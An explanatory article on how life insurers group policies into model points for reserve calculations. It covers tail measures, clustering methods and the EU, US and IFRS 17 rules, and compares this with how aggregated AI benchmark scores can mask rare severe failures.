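# Grouping Insurance Policies into Model Points, and Whether Grouped AI Test Results Hide Rare Severe Failures

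## Insurance reserves and AI test scores: the background

In life insurance, a model point is one policy that represents a group of policies in a calculation. Insurers have to estimate what their contracts will cost over several decades under many economic scenarios, and they use model points because doing this for every policy can take too long. This often works well, but it is riskier when most of the cost comes from a few policies or a few bad economic outcomes.

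People who test AI systems also replace many results with a few. An evaluator may give a model thousands of prompts and publish one percentage for each type of task. A model with a high percentage may still fail badly on a handful of prompts. Actuaries have spent years measuring how much accuracy they lose by grouping policies, but no published work appears to compare the use of model points with this practice in AI testing.

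### What a reserve is for

A reserve is the amount an insurer records as a liability for benefits it has promised but not yet paid. *Life Insurance Reserve Review*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), gives the traditional formula as the present value of future guaranteed benefits minus the present value of the net premiums the insurer still expects to collect. US state regulators write common rules through NAIC. A net premium is the part of the premium that pays for benefits rather than expenses or profit. Present value is the amount that would grow into a future payment if the insurer invested it today. At 4 percent interest, $100,000 due in 20 years has a present value of about $45,600.

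A customer typically pays the same premium every year, but the chance of dying goes up with age. Valdez (2015) points out in *Policy Values*, a set of university lecture notes, that the expected cost of paying benefits generally increases over the contract term. The early premiums are therefore more than the cover costs at that age, and the insurer has to keep the excess as a reserve for later years, when the premiums are less than the cost.

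Regulators want a conservative estimate that protects policyholders and keeps companies solvent, the stated aim of NAIC's *Valuation Manual* (2023). US life insurers held $6.57 trillion in policy reserves at the end of 2024, according to the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) statistical yearbook, *Fact Book 2025* (2025). About two-thirds was for annuities, contracts that build up savings or pay them out as income. Life insurance itself made up 29 percent, down from 51 percent in 1980.

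To calculate a reserve with a cash-flow model, an actuary projects each contract forward in steps of a month or a year. Each step requires estimates of how many customers are still alive, how many have cancelled, what they pay in, what the company pays out and what its investments earn. Someone who buys lifelong cover at 30 may die at 90, so the projection can run for sixty years, and the effects of small changes in the assumptions add up.

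For most of the industry's history, calculating reserves took little computing. Regulators prescribed the mortality table and the interest rate, and insurers put them into a formula. That changed with what US regulators call principle-based valuation, in which the insurer chooses some of the methods or assumptions itself. Variable annuities, whose value follows the markets, moved to a version of it at the end of 2009. NAIC's *Changes for 2026 Valuation Manual* (2025) includes a new principle-based framework for non-variable annuities.

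### What a guarantee adds

In a plain variable annuity, the customer's money is invested in funds, and the customer bears the loss if the funds fall. Many contracts add a guarantee. Under one common form, the guaranteed minimum accumulation benefit, the insurer promises that the customer will have at least a stated amount on a stated date. If the fund is worth less than that amount on that date, the insurer pays the shortfall; otherwise it pays nothing and keeps the fees it charged for the guarantee.

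If a fund ends $30,000 below the promised amount, such a guarantee costs the insurer $30,000, but the insurer does not earn $30,000 if the fund ends $30,000 above it. *Clustering techniques* (Dattani, Freedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, describes guarantees as option-like, meaning that their cost does not change in proportion to the fund. An insurer therefore cannot find the average cost of a guarantee by calculating its cost for an average fund.

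Selling more policies does little to reduce market risk. Deaths among 10,000 customers are close to independent, so the total is fairly predictable, but a market crash affects all 10,000 contracts at once. The insurer therefore has to project its policies under many scenarios. A scenario is one simulated path of interest rates, share prices or other conditions.

Suppose an insurer has promised a customer $100,000 at maturity and projects the fund under ten equally likely scenarios. If we ignore interest and fees, the results might look like this.

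| Scenario | Fund at maturity | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $180,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $165,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 5 | $140,000 | $0 |
| 6 | $125,000 | $0 |
| 7 | $115,000 | $0 |
| 8 | $105,000 | $0 |
| 9 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The average fund is $131,000, well above the promised amount, so an actuary who ran only that average case would conclude the guarantee costs nothing. The mean payment is $8,000. Neither figure is a good guide to what the insurer would need in a bad market.

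For that, regulators use the conditional tail expectation (CTE), the average result over the worst scenarios. The number after "CTE" is the percentage of scenarios left out of the average. CTE 80 therefore covers the worst 20 percent, here scenarios 9 and 10. Their results are $20,000 and $60,000, so CTE 80 is $40,000, five times the mean. NAIC defines CTE the same way and gives the example of CTE 70, the average of the highest 30 percent of outcomes. Other fields call the same quantity expected shortfall, CVaR or Tail-VaR.

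A contract that cost the insurer $8,000 in every scenario would have the same mean as this one, but its CTE 80 would also be $8,000. The CTE 80 captures this difference between the contracts, but it is calculated from only the two worst of the ten scenarios. If the fund in scenario 10 had ended at $10,000 instead of $40,000, the mean would have risen by $3,000 and the CTE 80 by $15,000. An error in either of the two worst scenarios affects the CTE 80 five times as much as the mean, while a small error in scenarios 1 to 7 would not change the CTE 80.

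An insurer with many policies adds up their costs within each scenario before ranking the scenarios and averaging the worst. The "tail" in the name therefore refers to the scenarios that are worst for the company as a whole, not to the worst policies. One policy's gain may offset another's heavy loss in the same scenario, and the total shows only the difference.

### Why valuing every policy takes so long

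Policy-by-policy (or seriatim) valuation projects the cash flows of each policy separately and adds up the results. Reynolds (2010), in *Model Compression and Stochastic Modeling*, wrote that for most companies the new rules on variable annuities meant running more than 100,000 policies through 1,000 or more scenarios, which is at least 100 million projections. If each projection covers 30 years in monthly steps, the total is at least 36 billion policy-months. A company that also models how it will hedge its guarantees in the financial markets may have to project each policy thousands of times within every scenario.

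Reynolds used a real block of more than 100,000 variable annuities, slightly altered for confidentiality, with about $9.5 billion in customers' accounts and several kinds of guarantee. Valued policy by policy, the block needed $143.6 million at CTE 70 beyond its starting assets. The result for one kind of guarantee, a promised minimum income, differed by $850 million between the two ends of a set of five market scenarios. Because results can vary this much with the market, even a sensible single forecast is not enough for this kind of product.

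Computers have become much faster since 2010, but running every policy through every scenario can still take too long. Dattani and colleagues found this with a portfolio of only about 30,000 annuities and 1,400 scenarios. Insurers also want to repeat the calculation with different assumptions, such as more customers cancelling, and each repeat takes as much computation as the first run.

### How an AI evaluation produces a score

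An AI evaluation consists of test items, each of which is a prompt or task with a rule for scoring the response. According to *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), researchers in most areas of AI test a system on many instances of a task, score it on each, and then combine the scores into a few metrics such as percentage accuracy. A standard set of such tasks is called a benchmark.

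The scoring rule can be simple. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), every benchmark item is a multiple-choice question with four to six options, and a model gets 1 for selecting exactly the correct option and 0 for anything else. Open-ended tasks need a rubric, which is a written set of grading criteria, and a grader to apply it, which is increasingly another language model. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) used two AI judges to rate the quality of 3,200 generated benchmark items, 200 for each of 16 requirements. Each judge rated each item from 1 to 5 in whole numbers on each dimension. The researchers averaged each judge's ratings, averaged the two judges, and multiplied by 20 to get a score out of 100. A pair of items rated 1 and 5 therefore scores 60, the same as a pair rated 3 and 3.

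A right-or-wrong score does not show how serious each failure is. If a model gives one user a slightly outdated date and another a dangerous drug dose, each counts as one failure unless the test's designers weight them differently. An insurer's figures do reflect size because they are in dollars, so a shortfall of $60,000 counts three times as much as one of $20,000.

Before running a test, the evaluator has to decide which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide to these decisions from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It also advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The evaluator also has to choose a number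 of items and trials that gives enough statistical power within the budget.

A trial is one run of the model on one item. Repeated trials are useful because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If a model fails an item in 1 run out of 20, the natural estimate of its failure probability on that item is 5 percent, but with so few runs the true probability could easily be much higher or lower.

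Averaging over both runs and items loses the same kind of information as the mean in the insurance example. For example, two models might each take a 100-item test 100 times. One fails each item in exactly one run. The other fails the same item in every run and always answers the other 99 correctly. Both score 99 percent. The second model is useless or worse for a user whose question resembles the item it always fails, but the score doesn't show this.

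Evaluators then sort results into summary categories. Each category is a named set of test items or behaviors that they report as one figure, such as the share of requests about weapons that a model refuses. Categories exist at several levels. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed common format for reporting evaluations, sorts whole benchmarks into 18 categories, including law, mathematics, hallucination and safety. Evaluators often average the results further. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, averaged one benchmark's gender and race bias scores into a single overall score, but also kept the two separate for other analyses.

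The final result is a headline figure, which for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, is the average accuracy over roughly 16,000 questions. Public leaderboards also combine the figures for several benchmarks into one composite. *AI Cartography* (2026) points out that this assumes, among other things, that each benchmark measures roughly one ability. If that assumption is wrong, the composite is hard to interpret.

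Anyone who doubts an average could check it against the item results, but these are often missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, used average scores partly because results for individual questions were unavailable for many of the tests. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4 percent of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. More recently, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish item results alongside the averages by default, wherever law and ethics allow.

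AI evaluation also has less settled rules than insurance. US regulators define the CTE in a manual and tell insurers when to apply it. The US standards agency NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing. The International Network excluded the interpretation of results from its guide.

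An average can be accurate for a whole group and still be a poor guide to some of its members. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy overall, but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5 percent of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8 percent of the time. An insurer's total can likewise be accurate to within a percent while the estimates for particular policies are far off, and that may be acceptable for setting a reserve. The question for both fields is when a summary of many different cases misleads about the worst of them.

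## What a model point is and how one is made

A model point consists of a scale factor and a single policy, with an age, a sum insured and all the other details a projection needs. The insurer projects that policy, multiplies the result by the scale factor, and adds up the results for all the model points. This works because most of the figures a life insurer wants are present values of expected cash flows, which are proportional to the number of identical policies. Kiermayer and Weiß (2019) make this property part of their formal definition of grouping in *Grouping of Contracts in Insurance Using Neural Networks*. The figures don't have to be proportional to any of the policy's details; for example, a year's cover at age 60 costs far more than twice as much as at age 30.

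If every group contained only identical policies, model points would therefore give the exact answer. In practice, the policies in a group are only similar, so the model points' result differs from the result of valuing every policy. This difference is the grouping error. Actuaries describe the reduction in the number of policies as a ratio, such as 10 to 1, or as a compression ratio, the share of policies that grouping removes. A 10 to 1 reduction is a compression ratio of 90 percent. At 99 percent, 100,000 policies become 1,000 model points.

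An insurer could also shrink the portfolio by drawing a random sample, say 1,000 of its 100,000 policies, and multiplying each result by 100. If only 50 of the policies are of some unusual type, there is about a 60 percent chance that the sample contains none of them, and if it contains one, that policy stands for 100. Grouping instead assigns every policy in the portfolio to a group, and the scale factor depends on what is in the group. The drawback is that the error from grouping has to be checked against a fuller calculation, whereas a random sample comes with a standard margin of error.

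Some methods create a model point by averaging the ages, account values and other details of the policies in a group, which produces a contract that no customer holds. Others pick a real policy from the group and scale it up.

### Banding by plan, age and issue year

The traditional method groups policies that match exactly on some recorded attributes, such as the plan, and fall into the same range on others, such as age at issue. According to Freedman and Reynolds (2008), in *Cluster analysis*, actuaries usually begin by combining policies that have the same plan and issue month and belong to similar customers. Then they put ages at issue into bands of five or ten years, or ignore differences in issue month or in how often the customer pays. These steps are easy to automate, but they rarely compress a portfolio by much more than 10 to 1.

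One reason is that each added attribute multiplies the number of possible groups. With 10 plans, 8 age bands, 20 issue years and two sexes, there are 3,200. Adding 5 risk classes makes 16,000, so a portfolio of 100,000 policies would average only about six policies per group.

To compress further, actuaries merge risk classes or treat a minor plan as if it were a major one. They have to know each minor plan well enough to decide which major plan it resembles, and they have to revise the rules whenever the company launches a new product. Variable annuities are especially hard to group. Two customers of the same age in the same plan may have very different guarantees relative to their account balances, and they can divide their money among the funds however they like. Freedman and Reynolds wrote that it is hard to produce a well-fitting model of these contracts by banding at compression ratios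 beyond 10 or 20 to 1.

Anyone can understand banding. Couloumy (2015), who compared grouping methods on a portfolio of 35,000 savings customers, lists this as its strength. Couloumy also lists drawbacks, including that the actuary has to decide which attributes matter and can't choose the number of groups in advance.

Statistical methods remove the second problem. In k-means, a common one, the actuary chooses the number of groups, *k*. *A Smart Way to Accelerate Model Runs Through In-force Data Compression* (Nagi, Kerr and Li, 2019) explains the steps. The computer picks *k* policies at random as starting centers and assigns every policy to the nearest center. It then moves each center to the average of its group and repeats the assignment until the groups stop changing. K-means is fast, but it is sensitive to outliers and to the random start. According to Kiermayer and Weiß, insurers often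 use the final centers, which are average policies, as model points.

Goffard and Guerrault (2015), in *Is it optimal to group policyholders by age, gender, and seniority*, proposed a two-step procedure for grouping savings contracts, where seniority means how long the customer has held the contract. A statistical method first partitions the policies into groups, and the insurer then constructs a representative policy for each group. They demonstrated the procedure on a real portfolio, using the cash-flow model that calculates the insurer's liabilities and capital requirement. AXA France had already made the procedure part of its valuation process, so by 2015 at least one large insurer was using a more sophisticated method than simple bands.

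An insurer that sorts policies by age, sum insured and duration is grouping by inputs, whether it uses bands or K-means. It assumes that policies with similar records will produce similar cash flows. This assumption is weak for guarantees, and averaging the inputs also biases the result in one direction. The alternative is to group by outputs, which means running the policies through a few scenarios and grouping those with similar results.

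### Cluster modeling

Freedman and Reynolds introduced a method of this kind, called cluster modeling, at Milliman in 2008. The insurer runs every policy through a few calibration scenarios, typically one to three. It uses the results to build a small model, then runs only that model through the full set of 1,000 or more scenarios.

The calibration scenarios don't need to be realistic. As Dattani and colleagues explain, they only have to reveal which policies will perform similarly in the realistic scenarios that matter. In one case, with 210,000 variable annuities, Freedman and Reynolds used two scenarios, one in which shares return 15 percent a year forever and one in which they lose 5 percent a year forever.

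The actuary then makes four choices:

- The location variables are the figures that the small model should reproduce, such as the present value of guarantee payments or of profit in each calibration scenario. Simple attributes like issue age can also serve.
- The size variable measures how big a policy is, usually by its account value or sum insured.
- Segments are sets of policies that the program may not mix. For a block of 1.1 million term life policies, Freedman and Reynolds used the issue year and the length of the term.
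- The last choice is the number of model points.

Segments also save time, because the program has to compare policies in pairs. Splitting a portfolio into ten equal segments cuts the number of pairs to about a tenth.

The program divides each location variable by the policy's size, so that a $500,000 policy and an otherwise identical $50,000 policy have the same location. It then puts the variables on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation across the portfolio, with larger policies counting for more. Finally, it multiplies each variable by a weight that the actuary has chosen. If *a*, *b* and so on are the resulting values, the distance between policies 1 and 2 is the ordinary straight-line distance:

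distance = √[(a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)² + …]

The weights determine which results the small model reproduces accurately. For the variable annuities, Freedman and Reynolds gave profit in the falling market a weight of 15, profit in the rising market 10, and most of the benefit payments 1. They found these weights by trial and error, and gave the falling market the highest because it was harder to match and because bad scenarios usually matter most. The resulting 250 model points matched profit in the falling market to within $4 million. They were much less accurate about where customers had invested, with one fund holding $742 million in reality but $439 million in the model.

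Next, the program calculates an importance for each policy:

importance = size × distance to the nearest policy in the same segment

The method finds the policy with the lowest importance, merges it into its nearest neighbor, and adds its size to the neighbor's. It repeats this until it reaches the chosen number of groups. Small policies and policies with a near-twin are merged long before large policies that are far from all others.

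When a policy merges into its neighbor, the neighbor grows, and this affects later merges. *Cluster Modeling* (Freedman and Reynolds, 2009) gives an example with six policies, three of which are close together and have sizes 49, 50 and 5. The policy of size 5 merges into the policy of size 49, which grows to 54. The policy of size 50 is now the less important of the two, so it merges into the other.

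Standard hierarchical clustering also merges one step at a time, but it treats each merged group as a new object and has to recalculate its distance from everything else. Couloumy calls this recalculation the method's main difficulty. In cluster modeling, the surviving policy stays where it was, so relatively little has to be recalculated.

Once the groups are final, the program picks the policy in each group that is closest to the group's average location, weighted by policy size. It multiplies that policy's amounts, such as premiums and account values, by the group's total size divided by the policy's own size. The customer's age stays the same. Nagi and colleagues mention instead taking the policy with the largest reserve, or the one whose reserve is closest to the group's average. Denuit and Trufin (2015) start from the risk measure and replace a mixed group with one contract while controlling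 the effect on the CTE.

### Five policies by hand

Suppose an insurer has five variable annuities in one segment and wants three model points. Size is the account value, and the only location variable is what the guarantee costs per $100 of account in one calibration scenario, a falling market. With a single variable, the scaling and the weight multiply every distance by the same number and can't change the order of the merges, so we can ignore them and measure importance in dollars.

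| Policy | Account value | Cost per $100 | Total cost | Nearest policy | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $3 | $15,000 | B, $1 away | $5,000 |
| B | $400,000 | $2 | $8,000 | A, $1 away | $4,000 |
| C | $300,000 | $10 | $30,000 | D, $3 away | $9,000 |
| D | $200,000 | $13 | $26,000 | C, $3 away | $6,000 |
| E | $5,000 | $60 | $3,000 | D, $47 away | $2,350 |

Policy E is small, but its guarantee costs 60 percent of the account, more than four times the rate of any other policy. It still has the lowest importance, so the program merges it into D first.

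E's importance here is the amount by which merging it into D changes the portfolio's total. E costs $3,000, but at D's rate a $5,000 account would cost only $650, so the merge lowers the total by $2,350. The program always makes the merge that changes the current total least. With several location variables, importance measures the combined change in all their totals after scaling and weighting.

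D now stands for $205,000, and its importance rises to $6,150. B now has the lowest importance, at $4,000, so the program merges it into A. That leaves three groups: A with B, C alone, and D with E. A and D represent their groups because they are the policies closest to the group averages. The program scales A by 1.8 and D by 1.025, and C keeps a factor of 1.

The model's total cost is $27,000 + $30,000 + $26,650 = $83,650, which is 2 percent above the true total of $82,000. The model overstates B by $4,000 and understates E by $2,350, so the two errors partly cancel. A reader who saw only the three model points could not tell that the insurer had sold a guarantee costing 60 percent of the account.

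The scale factors add up to 3.825, although there are five policies. For figures like the number of policies, Freedman and Reynolds suggest adding up the group's real values instead of scaling.

E would stay a separate model point if its account were larger. With an account of $20,000, its importance would be $9,400, and the program would merge B into A and then D into C. E's importance passes D's $6,000 when its account is about $12,800. A policy with a $5,000 account could also stay separate if its guarantee cost more than $133 per $100 of account, which is possible when the promised amount is far above what the account holds.

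E would remain separate whatever its size if the actuary had put it in its own segment, because the program would have nothing to merge it with. This protects an unusual policy only if someone has already noticed it, or if it belongs to a plan the actuary was going to separate anyway.

A milder calibration scenario can also cause the program to merge E, even when E's account is large enough to keep it separate under a harsher one. Suppose E has the $20,000 account, but the actuary calibrates on a milder fall in which its guarantee costs $3.10 per $100. Assume the other four policies cost the same as before. E is now almost identical to A, its importance is only $20, and the program merges it into A immediately. If the market then fell far enough to raise E's cost to $60 per $100, E would cost the insurer $12,000, but the model would put the cost at $600 because it uses A's rate.

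### Replicating policies

The actuary must choose weights for cluster modeling, and it isn't obvious in advance which ones will give an acceptable fit. Dattani and colleagues describe a way to automate the choice. The actuary sets a tolerance for each variable, such as 1 percent, and the program raises the weights of variables that miss their tolerances and clusters again. In one test, this raised the weight on the main present value from 10 to about 40, but some of the other variables still missed their tolerances.

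Their second method, replicating policies, starts from the tolerances. It gives each policy a scale factor and requires that, for every location variable, the total of the scaled policies match the portfolio's total within the tolerance. Among these solutions, it looks for one with small scale factors, few of them above zero, and a small remaining error. This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added together. Policies with a factor of zero drop out, and the rest are the model points.

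The five policies above show how this differs from clustering. With E back at $5,000, the accounts total $1,405,000 and the guarantee costs total $82,000. Scaling A by 1.67, C by 1.90 and the other three policies by zero matches both totals exactly in the calibration scenario. This is also the solution with the smallest sum of scale factors. But neither A nor C represents a particular set of customers. In cluster modeling, an actuary can look up which policies a model point represents. Dattani and colleagues note that the replicating-policies method does not include that link.

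This method calculates the number of model points, whereas in cluster modeling the actuary sets it. The number depends heavily on how many variables the actuary wants to match. With 25 basic location variables, Dattani and colleagues' 30,000 annuities needed only 30 model points. Another portfolio, of 55,000 policies, needed 840 because the variables included the cash flows for every projection year as well as present values. The method is designed to handle hundreds of variables, while cluster modeling generally works better with a shorter, carefully chosen list.

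Matching more cash flows doesn't guarantee a better model. At Allianz France, a consulting firm had proposed linear optimization on projected cash flows. *Méthode de compression d'un portefeuille de contrats d'assurance vie* (Kouyaté, 2022), an actuarial thesis written at the company, instead used K-means on exit probabilities, the chances that a contract will end at various times. These probabilities are derived from the policy's details and then used to project its cash flows. The K-means method reduced the number of policies by 87 percent and had less than half the error of the linear method.

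### Grouping with a neural network

Kiermayer and Weiß wanted model points that, like those from cluster modeling, would reproduce a chosen result, but that didn't have to be real policies. Such points are hard to find because an actuary can calculate the reserve for any given contract but can't easily work backward from a reserve to a contract.

They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the reserve calculation. For term life insurance, the network takes the customer's age, the sum insured, the contract's duration, the time already elapsed and the interest rate, and predicts the reserve for every remaining year. The original calculation works in whole years, but the network's predictions change smoothly with small changes in its inputs. They could therefore use it to check, for example, whether making the customer slightly older would bring the reserves closer to a target.

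K-means then groups the policies by their input data, and each group's average contract serves as a first guess at its representative. With the network's weights held fixed, a computer adjusts this contract step by step until its predicted reserves match the average reserves of the policies in the group. The finished contract, multiplied by the number of policies in the group, is the model point. Kiermayer and Weiß also tried skipping K-means and adjusting all the model points together to fit the whole portfolio.

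Kiermayer and Weiß reduced 100,000 simulated term life contracts to between 10 and 100 model points, and their average error was roughly a seventh to a thirteenth of that of K-means alone. The resulting contracts can be odd, with fractional ages or durations, and quite different contracts can have the same reserves. Kiermayer and Weiß suggest adding constraints, such as keeping the age within the range of the group's real customers.

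The method also depends on the network's predictions, which were poor for the smallest contracts. Among term life contracts whose highest reserve was below 0.1 percent of the largest in the data, the network used for grouping overestimated reserves by 127 percent on average. The paper attributes this to training on squared errors, which gives the most influence to contracts with large reserves.

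## When insurers value each policy and when they may group

Insurers group policies to save computing time and money. When Freedman and Reynolds introduced cluster modeling in 2008, they gave the example of a calculation that needed 63 trillion policy projections. At 10,000 projections a second, this would take one computer about 200 years.

Totals this large usually come from nested calculations. Within every scenario, the insurer revalues its guarantees at many future dates, and each revaluation needs its own set of scenarios. With 100,000 policies, 1,000 scenarios, 360 monthly dates and 1,000 further scenarios at each date, the insurer runs 36 trillion projections. Without nesting, it runs the 100 million projections mentioned earlier, which take less than three hours at that speed.

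Cloud computing has made the large calculations possible. Policies and scenarios can run independently, so an insurer could rent 10,000 machines and finish the 63 trillion projections in about a week. That would take about 1.75 million hours of machine time. At an assumed price of 10 cents an hour, one run costs about $175,000, and repeating it with 40 different sets of assumptions costs $7 million. The consultancy WTW writes in *Setting the decision-making compass* that computing power has technically removed the old limits on time and detail, but that an insurer may not be able to afford the greatest speed and accuracy.

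### The European test

The EU has regulated insurers since 2016 under a regime called Solvency II. Article 35 of its main implementing regulation, which appears in EIOPA's *Homogeneous risk groups of life insurance obligations*, makes policy-by-policy projection the rule. (EIOPA is the EU's insurance supervisory authority.) The rule applies to the best estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of the present value of future cash flows. An insurer may group policies only if projecting each one would be an undue burden, and the grouping must also meet three conditions:

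- The risks of the policies in a group do not differ significantly in nature or complexity.
- The grouping does not misrepresent the risk or misstate the policies' expenses.
- The grouping is likely to give approximately the same best estimate as valuing every policy, particularly for guarantees and options.

An insurer that can easily run the full calculation is therefore not allowed to group, even if its model points would give almost the same answer. Article 35 does not define an undue burden, but the argument for one presumably gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

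The conditions can also conflict. In the earlier example with five annuities, merging policy E into policy D changed the total cost by less than 3 percent, so the merge might meet the third condition, but the first is harder to judge. Both policies have the same kind of guarantee, but E's costs $60 per $100 of account and D's costs $13. An actuary could call this a difference in the size of the risk or in its nature. With replicating policies, it isn't clear how to apply the first condition, because the method doesn't assign policies to groups.

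The third condition also covers only the best estimate, which is an average over all scenarios. A grouping could reproduce that average closely and still be inaccurate in the worst scenarios. A supervisor who objected would have to argue under the second condition that the grouping misrepresents the risk.

In October 2025, the European Commission adopted many changes to the regulation to match a revised directive that applies from January 30, 2027. The memorandum that opens *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) describes the main changes, none of which concerns the grouping of policies. The closest change allows some exceptions to the rule that insurers must calculate capital requirements for each asset inside an investment fund. The Commission attaches conditions to these exceptions so that they don't conceal risks.

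### The American test

US rules for individual life insurance require some calculations for every policy and allow grouping in others. They are in VM-20, a chapter of the *Valuation Manual*, which defines three reserves:

- The net premium reserve comes from a formula with prescribed assumptions. The insurer has to calculate it policy by policy.
- The deterministic reserve comes from projecting cash flows under a single scenario.
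- The stochastic reserve comes from projecting them under many scenarios and taking the CTE 70.

According to a flowchart in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Life Principle-Based Reserves (PBR) Under VM-20* (2020), an insurer that calculates all three reserves holds the largest, if we ignore an adjustment for premiums that are due. It can skip the stochastic reserve for policies that pass an exclusion test, and for some products it can skip the deterministic reserve too. It does this separately for term insurance, for universal life insurance with secondary guarantees, and for everything else.

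An insurer may use simplifications and what NAIC calls modeling efficiency techniques, such as grouping policies to build a smaller model. The insurer must show that the technique doesn't understate the reserve by a material amount, and that the expected value of the reserve is no lower with the technique than without it.

This test is one-sided, so a model that overstates the reserve by 5 percent passes, while one that understates it by 5 percent would probably fail. The requirement about expected value also rules out small but consistent errors in one direction. A method that always gives a reserve 0.1 percent too low fails, even if 0.1 percent is immaterial, but one that is equally likely to be 0.1 percent too high or too low can pass.

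In Europe, by contrast, the grouped result has to be approximately the same as a policy-by-policy calculation, so an error in either direction counts. US regulators worry most about a figure that is too low because a US reserve is meant to be conservative. The European best estimate is meant to be neutral, and insurers add a separate risk margin to it.

The insurer writes its own standard for what counts as material. NAIC suggests a form such as "more than X dollars or Y% of the reserve, whichever is greater", with values that won't need regular revision. The insurer judges materiality against the size of the reserve, not against its total reserves or surplus. The standard applies to each of the three reserves separately, so an insurer can't dismiss a grouping error in its stochastic reserve just because the formula reserve is higher this year.

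The surest way for an insurer to satisfy the test is to calculate the reserve with and without the technique and compare the results, which NAIC calls a brute force demonstration. Doing this for every calculation would save no time, but the insurer may calculate the deterministic and stochastic reserves up to three months before the reporting date and then adjust them, so it doesn't have to fit a full run into the busiest weeks of the year. NAIC also accepts other evidence for some techniques. For example, an insurer that uses fewer scenarios can offer a mathematical argument that the error stays within a certain limit, if the state's insurance commissioner finds it satisfactory.

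Under this test, an insurer may approximate a required step but can't leave it out. For example, NAIC says an insurer can't ignore the losses on term policies after the level-premium period ends. This wording is from the 2024 edition of the manual. Neither NAIC's *Amendments for the 2026 Valuation Manual* (2025) nor its *Life Amendments to the 2027 Valuation Manual* (2026) lists a change to the test.

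Neither the European nor the American test sets a percentage for grouping error. WTW considers 2 percent in either direction a reasonable guideline for comparing a model's starting values with the actual ones. For a large portfolio, 2 percent can be a lot of money, so WTW suggests combining the percentage with dollar limits, such as a minimum of $5 million and a maximum of $25 million. It also advises actuaries to look for errors that cancel out, by checking the main segments or even individual policies, and to explain differences that are within the tolerance.

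### When gains may cancel losses

Besides saving computing time, insurers group policies to follow accounting and reserve rules, which determine which policies' gains may offset other policies' losses in the reported figure. Offsetting would matter even with unlimited computing power, because an insurer can value every policy exactly and still add the results together in a way that hides losses.

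IFRS 17, the international accounting standard for insurance contracts, limits this kind of offsetting. It took effect in 2023 and applies in most large economies outside the US. An insurer first sorts its contracts into portfolios of contracts that have similar risks and that it manages together. It then divides each portfolio into at least three groups: contracts that are loss-making ("onerous") when the insurer first records them, contracts that have no significant possibility of becoming onerous later, and the rest. The insurer reports the expected loss on an onerous group immediately, but spreads the expected profit on the other groups over the years of cover.

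Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 contracts and expects to earn $100 on each of 900 and lose $500 on each of the other 100. If it could treat them all as one group, it would expect a profit of $40,000, spread over the life of the contracts, and would report no loss. Under IFRS 17, it reports a loss of $50,000 immediately and a profit of $90,000 over time. The total is the same, but investors learn in the first year that a tenth of the contracts are expected to lose money.

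The insurer can still use model points, because IFRS 17 allows it to estimate cash flows for a larger set of contracts and then allocate the results to the groups. The insurer also doesn't have to examine every contract separately if it has good evidence that a whole set belongs in the same group. But if a model point combines profitable and onerous contracts before they are sorted into groups, the insurer may miss the loss. It therefore has to set the reporting groups first and keep each clustering segment within one group.

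The most disputed rule in IFRS 17, the annual cohort requirement, bars insurers from grouping contracts issued more than a year apart. Insurers don't regroup contracts later, so a contract that was profitable when sold stays in its group even if it becomes loss-making. Without annual cohorts, profits from other years could offset the loss. For example, if contracts sold in 2024 now have an expected loss of $3 million and similar contracts from other years have an expected profit of $8 million, a single combined group would show a $5 million profit, whereas with annual cohorts the insurer has to report the $3 million loss.

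European insurers objected to separating contracts into annual cohorts when customers share the returns on a common pool of investments. In many of these contracts, customers who joined in good years in effect support those who joined in bad years. The insurers argued that splitting such a pool by year was expensive and produced artificial results, because no year's contracts stand alone. The International Accounting Standards Board kept the rule when it amended IFRS 17 in 2020, because it thought investors would otherwise lose useful information about how profitability changes from one year's contracts to the next. The EU adopted the standard in 2021 but let companies opt out of annual cohorts for certain contracts of this kind.

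Both sides had a point. If customers share the losses, a separate figure for each year suggests a risk that the insurer doesn't bear in that form. But once the pool can no longer pay what the insurer has guaranteed, the insurer has to pay the difference, and a combined figure can delay when investors see this.

### The aggregation benefit in US annuities

US regulators faced a similar question about non-variable annuities, and in 2026 they loosened their rule. The new chapter on these products, VM-22, sorts most of them into accumulation annuities, which build up savings, and payout annuities, which pay an income. *VM-22 guidelines set to reshape annuity reserving* (Cueto, 2025) gives fixed indexed annuities as an example of accumulation annuities and pension risk transfers as an example of payout annuities. The chapter took effect in January 2026 and becomes mandatory in January 2029.

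An insurer can often hold less money if it calculates one reserve for both categories instead of a separate reserve for each, because the two categories have different worst scenarios. When interest rates fall, the insurer earns less on the money behind its payout annuities but still owes the same income. When rates jump, customers with accumulation annuities may cash out to get better rates elsewhere, and the insurer has to sell bonds that have lost value. The table gives invented costs, in millions of dollars, for ten equally likely scenarios.

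| Scenarios | Payout | Accumulation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: rates fall | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 4–7: rates stay level | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 8–10: rates jump | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **CTE 70** | **30** | **40** | **50** |

The two separate reserves add up to $70 million, but the combined reserve is $50 million. The $20 million difference, called the aggregation benefit, comes from taking the worst three scenarios for the whole company instead of the worst three for each category. It would be the same if the insurer had valued every policy exactly.

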